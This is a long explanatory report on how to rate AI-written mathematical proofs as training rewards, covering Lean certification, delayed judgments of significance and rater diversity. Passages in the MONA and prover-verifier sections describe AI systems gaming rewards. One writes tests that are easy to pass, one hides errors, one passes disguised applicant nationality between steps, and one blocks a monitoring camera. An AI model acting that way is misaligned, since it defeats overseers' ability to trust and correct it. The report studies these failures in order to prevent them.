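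*Potential isotriviality of isocrystals and proper covers* (2026) shows how hard it can be in ordinary research to divide the credit between an AI system and the mathematicians who use it. The mathematicians had proved a special case of the main theorem without AI. They then asked ChatGPT to prove it in full generality, and it produced a simpler proof that also covered the general case. They checked the arguments and references themselves and rewrote the material for publication. A good rating for the published paper would reflect all of this work, so ChatGPT's developer could not tell from the rating how good the original proof was.

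Another option is to extract a paper's ideas instead of rewriting it. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) does this for 38 groups of results in OpenAI's October release, listing the mathematical tools that each seems to introduce, where they came from and what doubts remain. Some of the tools turned out to be adaptations whose sources deserved fuller credit. Such a list is quick to read and contains little of the original prose. However, an extractor can overlook an idea or make an ordinary one sound important. The paper also says that experts should check its verdicts on novelty because its literature searches were incomplete.

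### Correcting for length

Length is easier to measure than style, so a developer can correct for it statistically. Leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's preferences already do this. The usual method is to fit a line that predicts ratings from length, then subtract the predicted effect from each rating.

Correcting proof ratings for length can remove real quality along with the bias. Suppose each standard deviation of extra length raises a rating by 0.4 points because long proofs look thorough, and by another 0.3 because they justify more steps. A line fitted to ratings against length then has a slope of 0.7, so the correction subtracts 1.4 points from a proof two standard deviations longer than average. Of those 1.4 points, 0.6 reflected better mathematics. Training a system on the corrected ratings would not reward it for including the extra steps.

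To isolate the bias, the developer can pad some proofs with harmless material and give the padded and unpadded versions to different raters. The difference in their scores estimates the 0.4. This estimate may go out of date as training changes the outputs, and the system may start using other features that make a proof look thorough, such as extra lemmas or section headings. A page limit like First Proof's is cruder, but it needs no estimate and saves referees' time.

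### What a computer check leaves open

Formal proof offers the most complete protection against a halo effect on correctness, because prose has no influence on Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as taking expertise and persuasion out of the process. AI systems have made it much faster to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November its researchers said the same work took 30 hours. But a paper from Meta in May that claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks was full of errors.

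A formal proof may not match the written proof it accompanies. On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Liu, it concerned a fluid with an outside force acting on it and came with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument, so the Lean check gives no assurance about the argument a human referee would read.

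The mismatch doesn't seem to invalidate the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* adds that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, which Hansen's team found only after two weeks of detailed checking. So even with a complete formal proof, somebody had to do that checking to establish what it proved and how.

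Hansen also gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. A faithful translation has to resolve every ambiguity in the prose, and he argues that no general method can do this, even if it is allowed to revise its answers. A program that can revise its answer can eventually be right about whether another program halts. It answers "no" and changes to "yes" if the other program stops. Mathematicians count this as needing one limit, and Hansen argues that no fixed number of nested limits is enough to resolve ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and most papers may be far easier to translate, so the mistranslations he documents are stronger evidence of a practical problem.

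The Lean proof earns the reward for correctness and the paper earns the reward for exposition, but nothing requires the two to contain the same argument. A system trained on ratings could therefore pair a correct but unreadable formal proof with an attractive explanation that doesn't work. The certificate might also create a halo effect, if referees who know that Lean has accepted the theorem read the paper less carefully. *What the Machine Invented* recommends reconciling documentation and Lean code theorem by theorem. An organiser could similarly check a random sample of steps in each paper against the Lean proof, and withhold the reward for exposition if they don't match.

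The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, avoided part of this problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean and said he had found it with Claude. He used a formal statement that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already written for Mathlib, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

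A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. In training, people should therefore write and agree on the formal statement before the system starts work. They can do this for a known problem but not for a theorem the system chooses itself.

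Nobody can yet rate the exposition, because there is hardly any. In early December, International Business Times reported that no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct. If so, Lean accepted an original that was more than 99% unnecessary.

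### Should exposition count?

Even if a developer can score correctness and exposition separately, many mathematicians would object to dropping exposition from the reward, because they share Thurston's view that mathematics is meant to produce understanding. Mint reports that twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a letter in September 2026 that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. By that standard, a system that produces more theorems without adding to anyone's understanding is gaming its reward, even if every theorem is true.

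Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof in the Navier–Stokes paper was technically correct, but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". A rating of the result alone would include this potential, unlike a rating of the paper as it stood. The developer needs both ratings to know whether the system should look for better theorems or explain the ones it has more clearly.

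In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, so an argument that nobody can follow is not a proof. On this definition, correctness and exposition can't be fully separated. But even someone who accepts the definition can use a Lean check to learn that a theorem is true, then ask separately whether anybody understands why.

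Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that credit for human research should exclude whatever standard AI tools can reproduce. Similar reasoning could support giving exposition less weight. If such tools can turn any correct argument into clear prose, a developer might as well reward the argument and have the prose written later. But the tools don't seem to be that good yet for the hardest results. Liu argues that people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used AI to find it.

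If exposition counts, a developer has to avoid rewarding prose that merely impresses. One approach is the prover–verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), which reward solutions that a weaker AI verifier can check. This training made solutions easier to read, but a system rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems. The system also got better at hiding errors when it played the "sneaky" role, so the method depends on a verifier that can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

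Later work moved from school problems to full proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards a system for assessing its own work honestly, which encourages it to point out gaps in its proofs. This helps a referee more than smooth prose that hides them. Neither project tested whether research mathematicians learned more from the resulting proofs.

A proof can be easy to check and still teach very little, as the Riemann proof shows. To reward understanding, a developer could test readers instead of asking whether they liked the paper. One reader might look for a planted error, and another might explain the main idea or use the method on a related problem. Good prose would then raise the reward only if it helped readers do these tasks. Such tests take much longer than giving a score out of ten, and a reader who has understood one version of a proof can't judge the next version afresh.

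## What is gained by waiting before judging significance?

In the first week after a theorem is announced, nobody has had time to use it, so raters judge its significance from clues such as how famous the problem is, how long it stayed open and what the announcement claims. A system in training can learn to do better on these clues without producing better mathematics, for instance by choosing famous problems over fruitful ones.

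The age of a problem is an especially unreliable clue. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's distance conjecture in May. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks experts had made little progress on it partly because they believed it was true, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (2026). So a problem can stay open for decades even when its solution is within reach. Age is even weaker evidence when a system tries thousands of problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems before the October release, and the company published results on 372. Those 372 problems were probably easier than the unsolved ones with similar reputations.

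Given time, sometimes only a few days, readers find errors, shorten proofs, use results in their own work and notice links to other papers. In August, OpenAI announced results on problems on which it said there had been no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts who then read the nearly 250-page paper closely found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

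### Two months of the October release

Many mathematicians judged OpenAI's 722 manuscripts within a day. One paper proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote, "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejected the claim that the release advanced mathematics and called the release "a demonstration of power".

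Hardly anyone could have based a verdict on the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history, but added that apparently no human had yet understood more or less any of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards that result. She compared the paper to the writing of someone on psychedelics and complained that it named earlier work without explaining its relevance. The proof had a Lean certificate, so her difficulty was with the exposition and not necessarily the theorem.

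The first corrections also came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one of them and the other two used a construction from that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, and a company representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) reports.

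Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London then looked at 30 of the papers in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae later reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The paper that Kontorovich praised lost some of its importance for a different reason. It showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The full Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on a single line, so a proof of the hypothesis also proves the October theorem. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November, 45 days after OpenAI's release. The October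 paper could still matter for its method, especially as people had edited it for readability and Alpöge's proof still lacked a readable account.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had already simplified his work by removing technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. He also said he did not know whether anybody understood the proof, and the report describes it as still unchecked. If the proof is wrong, whatever Kim has built on it may be wrong too, so early reuse is weak evidence of significance until somebody checks the proof.

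Two months was long enough to remove some errors and change the standing of at least one theorem, but far too short to settle the significance of most of the other theorems.

### Checking a proof is a different kind of delay

A proof's correctness does not depend on what happens after publication. Waiting helps to establish it only because somebody uses the time to check the proof, and a developer can shorten the wait by paying for more checking or by using the proof assistant Lean. Significance depends partly on what other mathematicians do next, which a developer can't buy in the same way. The committee that examined OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory was mainly dealing with the time needed to check correctness.

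Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four known fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It gave the proof to five physicists, who decided when to release it. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's dates for the first two stages below.

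| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced a written proof | 9 September | – |
| OpenAI finished the Lean version | 16 October | 37 |
| OpenAI announced the result | 26 October | 10 |
| The committee declared itself satisfied | 10 November | 15 |
| The committee released the written proof | 25 November | 15 |

The committee mainly checked that the definitions and theorem in the Lean code matched the standard ones. Its fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee thinks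 these problems justify a short, fixed delay before release, so that an account of what the proof does and doesn't establish can appear with it. But it accepts that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and it released the remaining material pending discussion of the question among physicists.

Critics objected that OpenAI's announcement was public all along. Woit argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that keeping the material secret for a month prevented experts from challenging misleading claims. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), he also argues that OpenAI's proof is a weak kind of existence proof that the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes. Jaffe sat on the committee, which gives the committee's judgment some weight. However, the committee tested whether the theory is the right one, which isn't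 quite the same as whether the proof meets the terms of the prize.

The result's significance was still unsettled after a favourable check. The committee said in November that it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026).

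In training, a developer can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the paper without delay and delaying only the reward. Outsiders can then look for errors before the organiser records a verdict. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (2026) reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to publish results promptly.

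### How long later use takes to appear

Citations are the most common measure of later use, and in mathematics they accumulate slowly. About 90% of citations to mathematics journals fall outside the two-year window used for the standard impact factor, according to *Citation Statistics* (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2008), a report for the International Mathematical Union and two other societies.

Early citation counts can be a poor guide to later ones. Suppose one paper will eventually receive 40 citations and another 20, and that citations arrive at random, with a tenth of them coming in the first two years. After two years, the first paper has 4 citations on average and the second has 2. The second will be ahead about 15% of the time and level about 12% of the time. Choosing the paper with more citations at that point, and guessing in a tie, identifies the eventual leader in 79% of cases. Once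 half the citations have arrived, this rises to about 97%.

Some papers take much longer to be recognised. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, examined 22 million papers from many fields. They scored how delayed each paper's recognition was by drawing a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measuring how far its actual citations fell below the line in between. They found no sharp boundary between ordinary papers and late-recognised ones. One of their most extreme cases, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, became widely cited as a foundation of modern data analysis only about a century later, so a judgment made after two or even ten years would have missed its significance.

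Experts can't reliably predict how significant a new paper will prove to be. The evidence comes mainly from outside mathematics and from papers by humans. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) examined papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference in 2014. Reviewers' quality scores did not correlate with citations some seven years later among accepted papers, though they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones.

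Medical editors have also had trouble judging significance early. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals. The journals had rejected the 14 that later received the most citations.

Citations are an imperfect measure of significance, so some of these misses may not be the experts' fault. But the conference result is worrying for training because once a system produces mostly competent papers, the reward has to distinguish good work from better work, and the reviewers' scores had no predictive value for that distinction.

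### Four ways to use a later verdict

In the simplest design, when mathematicians first rate a result, the organiser schedules a second rating for a fixed date, perhaps two years later. Fixing the date in advance stops the developer from waiting until attention peaks. The second panel should not see the first rating, but should see the errors, simplifications and independent uses known by then. It also needs the original paper, so that the system doesn't get credit for other people's repairs. OpenAI's repository would allow this, because the company records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public.

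A developer who can't wait two years can give a provisional reward based on the first rating and correct it later. The correction usually comes too late to change the model that wrote the paper, but it can still improve the reward model. If results on famous problems score 2 points higher than comparable results at first, but only 0.5 points higher two years later, the developer can subtract 1.5 points when scoring new results on famous problems.

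Forecasting is another way to take a later outcome into account before it is known. Each rater estimates the probability of a definite event, such as three independent groups using the theorem within three years, rather than giving a general impression. The system receives a reward based on the forecast right away, and the rater is paid later according to how accurate the forecast was.

The payment should follow a proper scoring rule, one under which raters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a common example. It charges a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A rater who believes that the probability is t expects a penalty of

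t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²

which is smallest when p = t. If the rater believes that the chance is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while exaggerating it to 80% gives 0.46. The rule fails if raters can affect the outcome, for instance by using the theorem in their own papers, so the event should exclude their work.

Honest forecasts can still be wrong, especially when a field is changing quickly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on thezvi's blog, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. The forecasters may have been careful, but a panel predicting which theorems would matter in 2035 would have faced the same uncertainty.

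Another option is to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a job-training programme in California and showed that researchers could have estimated its effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data. In mathematics, the short-term measures might include a shorter proof by somebody else, use in a graduate course, or a citation from a distant field.

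The method assumes that the short-term measures capture every way the programme affects the long-term outcome. Training on the prediction would break this assumption. If early citations predict lasting importance in ordinary papers, a system could learn to attract early citations in ways unrelated to lasting importance. The developer would have to keep checking the prediction against real long-term outcomes, and so would still have to wait for them.

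### Learning from papers that are already old

Using old papers avoids the delay, because their later citations are already on record. Tong and colleagues trained a judge on such records. Pairing papers from the same field and period keeps the judge from simply favouring older papers or busier fields. It can score a new idea in seconds, although its training data took years to accumulate.

The judge learns which papers were cited, whether or not they deserved to be. Within one field and year, a paper on a fashionable topic may attract more citations than a deeper one on a neglected topic. A famous author also attracts citations, and the text may contain clues to who the author is. A system trained against the judge could learn to propose fashionable topics.

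A developer could use other records of mathematicians' judgment, such as the Mathlib labels that Gangloff studied. These would avoid some of the fashions that affect citations, but they reflect other preferences, including the preference for long proofs of short statements.

### When a system can influence the later verdict

The main objection to rewarding later outcomes is that a system can bring them about without doing better mathematics. Significance depends partly on what the field pays attention to, and a paper can attract attention by being easy to extend, introducing memorable names or leaving many small follow-up problems. A system rewarded for outcomes five years later might therefore learn to make a topic fashionable. This gaming is hard to identify because mathematicians welcome some of the features that attract attention.

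Counting reuse is particularly risky when one system writes many papers. In the October release, two papers relied on another paper's construction, which turned out to be wrong. If a developer had counted each use as evidence of significance, the flawed paper would have gained credit from both. Reuse should count only when it comes from people who have no connection with the developer. Even that isn't a complete defence, because mathematicians now use the same AI systems to write their own papers, and a system may tend to cite work like its own.

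A company can also direct attention to particular results without its system learning anything. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). These may well help people understand the results, but a theorem with its own workshop will probably get more citations than an equally good theorem without one. If the company then rewarded its system for citations, it would be rewarding its own choice of workshop topics.

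People have gamed citations in mathematics for years. In 2023 the data company Clarivate left mathematics out of its list of highly cited researchers over concerns about manipulation. The field is small and its papers gather citations slowly, so a few cooperating authors can change the rankings.

Waiting also doesn't always remove the effects of early luck. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, and the groups developed independently. The same song could succeed in one group and do poorly in another, although the best songs rarely failed completely. Mathematicians have stronger reasons to use a theorem than its popularity, but a result that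 receives lavish praise on its first day may still get readers, and then citations, that an equally good one never gets.

### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) respond to this kind of objection in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Their method trains a system only on the immediate reward for each action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, so the system doesn't have to look ahead itself.

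Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step t to increase the total

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number, at most 1, that gives later rewards less weight. MONA adjusts it to increase only

r(t) + a(t)

where a(t) is the overseer's approval of that action. If publishing a paper is step t, its citations arrive in the later terms, which MONA leaves out. The system then gains nothing from a plan to steer the field's attention, unless the overseer approves of the plan.

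Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, none of which involved mathematicians. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it at the end for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the model kept writing useful tests. An AI overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the later reward for passing them did not count toward that step.

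In the second setting, a model reviewed a loan application and then made a decision based on its review. The rewards came from biased past decisions. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass disguised information about the applicant's nationality from the first step to the second, and MONA prevented this.

The third was a simple simulation in which a system earned points for pushing boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera was supposed to stop the system after that. With ordinary training, the system learned to block the camera with a box and keep pushing boxes in. The system trained with MONA pushed in only one.

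MONA protects only against plans that take several steps to raise the reward. If a confident introduction makes a good first impression on the overseer, the system will still learn to write confident introductions. MONA also sacrifices any good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as introducing a strange definition that becomes useful ten years later. That could be a heavy loss when judging significance, because the conference reviewers were poor at predicting which accepted papers would matter.

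Forecasts with delayed payment fit this approach well. Later outcomes determine what the forecasters earn, while the system's reward depends only on their forecasts at the time. But later outcomes would also affect the system's reward if the developer retrained the reward model on how the system's own papers fared. Papers that had started fashions would then raise the reward for similar papers, so the system could still learn to start fashions, only more slowly. The developer can avoid this by using outcomes only from other people's papers, but those outcomes won't reveal biases that only this system exploits.

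### A verdict on a model that no longer exists

First Proof's second and third batches were four months apart, and in that time OpenAI's entry changed from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a rating made after two years would arrive six model generations late, and one made after ten years, thirty generations late. The developer would learn what was wrong with a model's rewards only after training on that model had ended.

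Whether such a verdict is still useful depends on how quickly its lessons go out of date. In the citation example, counts after two years picked out the better-cited paper in 79% of cases, 29 percentage points better than guessing. Suppose that after ten years half the citations have arrived and the advantage is 47 points. If each generation makes 20% of the remaining lessons obsolete, 26% of them still apply after two years but only about 0.1% after ten. Multiplying the advantage by the share that still applies gives about 8 points for the shorter wait and almost nothing for the longer one. With a loss of 2% per generation, the two waits give about the same result, at 26 and 25 points, and the longer wait is better only if the loss is smaller than that.

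Mathematicians' tendency to overrate famous problems probably changes slowly, and a developer can already study it in old papers written by people. The tricks that a system discovers in training change much faster. To catch them, a second rating after a few months would be more useful than a better one after ten years. The earlier rating would rest mostly on errors and simplifications found since the first, because few mathematicians would have had time to use the result. Each second rating also takes expert time that could have gone to rating new work.

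## Which differences between raters reduce shared error?

A second panel that rates the same work months later will repeat the first panel's mistakes if its members learned mathematics in the same way. Choosing raters who differ from one another can avoid these repeated mistakes without waiting months, but only if the raters make mistakes on different proofs. For example, a topologist and an algebraist who both skip calculations that look routine will both miss a gap in one of those calculations.

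### How many raters a panel is worth

Suppose that every rater's error has variance v, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of m ratings would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

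| Raters on the panel | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

A panel never counts as more than 1/r independent raters, however large it is. In the earlier model of quality, bias and noise, bias and noise had equal variances, so r was 0.5 and the limit was two raters. Adding raters beyond ten therefore gained little.

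Lowering r, the correlation between raters' errors, can do more than adding raters. Suppose errors correlate at 0.5 within a group of like-minded raters and at 0.1 between two such groups. Two raters, one from each group, then count as about 1.8 independent raters, the same as ten from a single group.

Correlated misses also weaken vetoes. If two referees each miss 40% of flawed proofs independently, an average of 4.8 out of 30 flawed proofs get past both. That rises to 5.5 if their misses correlate at 0.1, and to 8.4 at 0.5.

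In all these calculations r is the correlation between referees' errors, not between their ratings. Two accurate referees give similar ratings because both respond to the quality of the proof, and an organiser could make a panel disagree more by adding people who guess. To estimate r, the organiser needs proofs with known faults, such as planted errors. If two referees each miss 20 of 50 planted errors, we would expect them both to miss about 8 of the same errors by chance. If they both missed the same 14, the correlation would be 0.5. The organiser could then compare pairs of referees from the same field with pairs from different fields to see whether mixing fields reduces shared error, although telling a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3 would take many more than 50 planted errors.

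### Subfield and research tradition

Mathematicians from different fields can apply different standards even to elementary arguments. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short undergraduate calculus argument was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were also more confident than those who accepted it.

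Raters drawn from only one of these groups would share its leniency or strictness, so mixing the groups should make raters' errors less correlated. But the average of a lenient standard and a strict one may not be the standard the developer wants. If raters disagree about how much detail a proof needs, it is better to settle that in their instructions than to leave it to the mix of people on the panel.

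Mathematicians seem to disagree about validity mainly when a proof is unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave five arguments to 94 mathematicians. There was strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid, but the mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They recognised these two as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. By contrast, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) found that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say when asked what "proof" means.

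Research tradition may therefore matter more for machine-written mathematics than for ordinary papers, because so much of it relies on computer checks. A mathematician who accepts a Lean certificate as proof would rate the Riemann proof very differently from one who insists on an argument that people can follow. If every rater accepted Lean certificates as proof, a system could stop producing readable arguments without lowering its ratings.

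Gangloff's study of Mathlib suggests that much the same features make a theorem stand out in every subfield, so mixing raters from different subfields may do less to reduce shared error in ratings of significance.

### Career stage and country

Judgments of beauty or usefulness leave more room for personal taste than judgments of validity. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty is not simplicity*, asked mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how well a long list of adjectives described it. The adjectives fell into four groups, which they called aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated. The study had 225 participants and 80 adjectives, according to a review of this research by Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*

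A follow-up, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), asked 112 mathematicians at American universities to rate the same proof, which shows that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof is from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of especially elegant proofs, whose editors call this one "simply the best". Only 31.5% of participants rated it above the midpoint for aesthetics, and 60.4% rated it below.

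The participants fell into three clusters:

- 51 found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not very intricate.
- 25 found it useful, but gave it low scores for beauty, precision and intricacy.
- 36 gave it low scores on all four dimensions, especially beauty.

Neither career stage nor research area significantly predicted the ratings. About half of the participants were PhD students or postdocs and nearly all the rest were faculty, so the result for career stage is fairly informative. The result for research area is weaker, because only 17% of participants were applied mathematicians or statisticians. They tended to find the proof more intricate and less useful than pure mathematicians did, and a larger sample might have confirmed this difference.

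A study of a single proof can't distinguish people who dislike that proof from people who give low scores to everything, so some of the 36 may be strict raters. In training, strictness does little harm if each rater sees many outputs, because the developer can subtract each rater's average from their scores.

Asking people to compare items avoids the problem. Sa and colleagues asked British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates to make comparisons, and found agreement about beauty both within and across the groups. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared proofs of the same proposition and agreed to an extremely high degree about which explained it better.

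The participants may have agreed because they recognised a real quality, or because they shared a taste that has little to do with quality. We can't tell which from these studies. In either case, Sa and colleagues give little reason to expect that adding raters from another country, or at another career stage, would lower the correlation between raters' errors about beauty. There may be other reasons to include them, such as fairness or a larger pool of experts.

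Some disagreement between raters is also noise. Sa and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeki and colleagues in which 15 mathematicians rated the beauty of 60 equations, then rated them again two or three weeks later in a brain scanner. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61, perhaps partly because the second scale had just three levels. If one person's ratings vary this much, much of the disagreement between people may have nothing to do with their backgrounds.

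### Raters who influence one another

Raters with different backgrounds can still make the same error if they defer to the same opinion. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein asked 203 mathematicians to rate the proof from the earlier study and told half of them that it came from *Proofs from the Book*. Sa and colleagues report that this raised ratings from pure mathematicians but not from applied mathematicians, and suggest that the collection is probably better known among pure mathematicians.

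A mixed panel may be less influenced by any one authority. Raters also need to record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. If the most senior member of a panel speaks first and the others move halfway towards that view, that member's error affects every rating. Discussion is still useful for clearing up factual questions, and the organiser can keep both the first verdict and the revised one.

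### Method of checking

Having raters check a proof in different ways may reduce shared error more than choosing raters with different backgrounds. One referee can read the proof line by line while another tests the theorem on examples and looks for a counterexample. A third can check that the cited results exist and match the proof's description of them.

These methods fail in different ways. A reader may miss a gap because the prose is confident, but the prose can't change the result of a calculation. A calculation may miss an error that appears only for very large numbers. Lean catches a faulty step that both would miss, but a person is more likely to notice that the statement being proved is wrong.

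Referees may not divide the work like this on their own. The mathematicians Weber observed used both examples and formal reasoning, so two referees could easily choose the same approach to the same step. An organiser can assign the methods instead. The argument for doing so is based on how the methods work, not on an experiment with mathematicians. Some theorems are also too abstract to test on examples.

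AI assistants could undo the benefit of having different referees if every referee uses one. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) built *IMProofBench*, a collection of research-level proof problems for AI systems. They report that different models sometimes arrive independently at the same false shortcut, and warn that this can create a false sense of consensus. Three referees who each ask a different model about a doubtful step may all get the same wrong answer.

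### Agreement between graders of research-level proofs

Schmitt and colleagues also measured how often human graders agree on AI-written proofs. Their benchmark has 77 problems, each written by a research mathematician in their own field. The problem's author normally grades the answers without seeing the models' names, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution).

For 43 of the problems, several people graded the answers independently, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of pairs and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. The second figure is high partly because a four-point scale leaves little room to disagree. If all four scores were equally common, two people grading at random would match 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time.

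Graders also ticked boxes for particular strengths and faults. They seem to agree more easily that a solution fails than on why it fails. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 68.9% on whether the answer showed mathematical insight and 66.7% on whether its logic was faulty.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so they can't reveal an error that both graders made. The grading page displays the author's solution, which could lead both graders to distrust a valid proof that uses a different approach. Schmitt and colleagues don't break the results down by the graders' backgrounds, so the figures don't show which differences between graders reduce shared error.

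One cause of disagreement was that the second grader sometimes didn't know that a result cited by the model exists and applies, and so marked a correct solution wrong. In these cases, the graders made different errors only because one of them knew less.

### Combining AI judges

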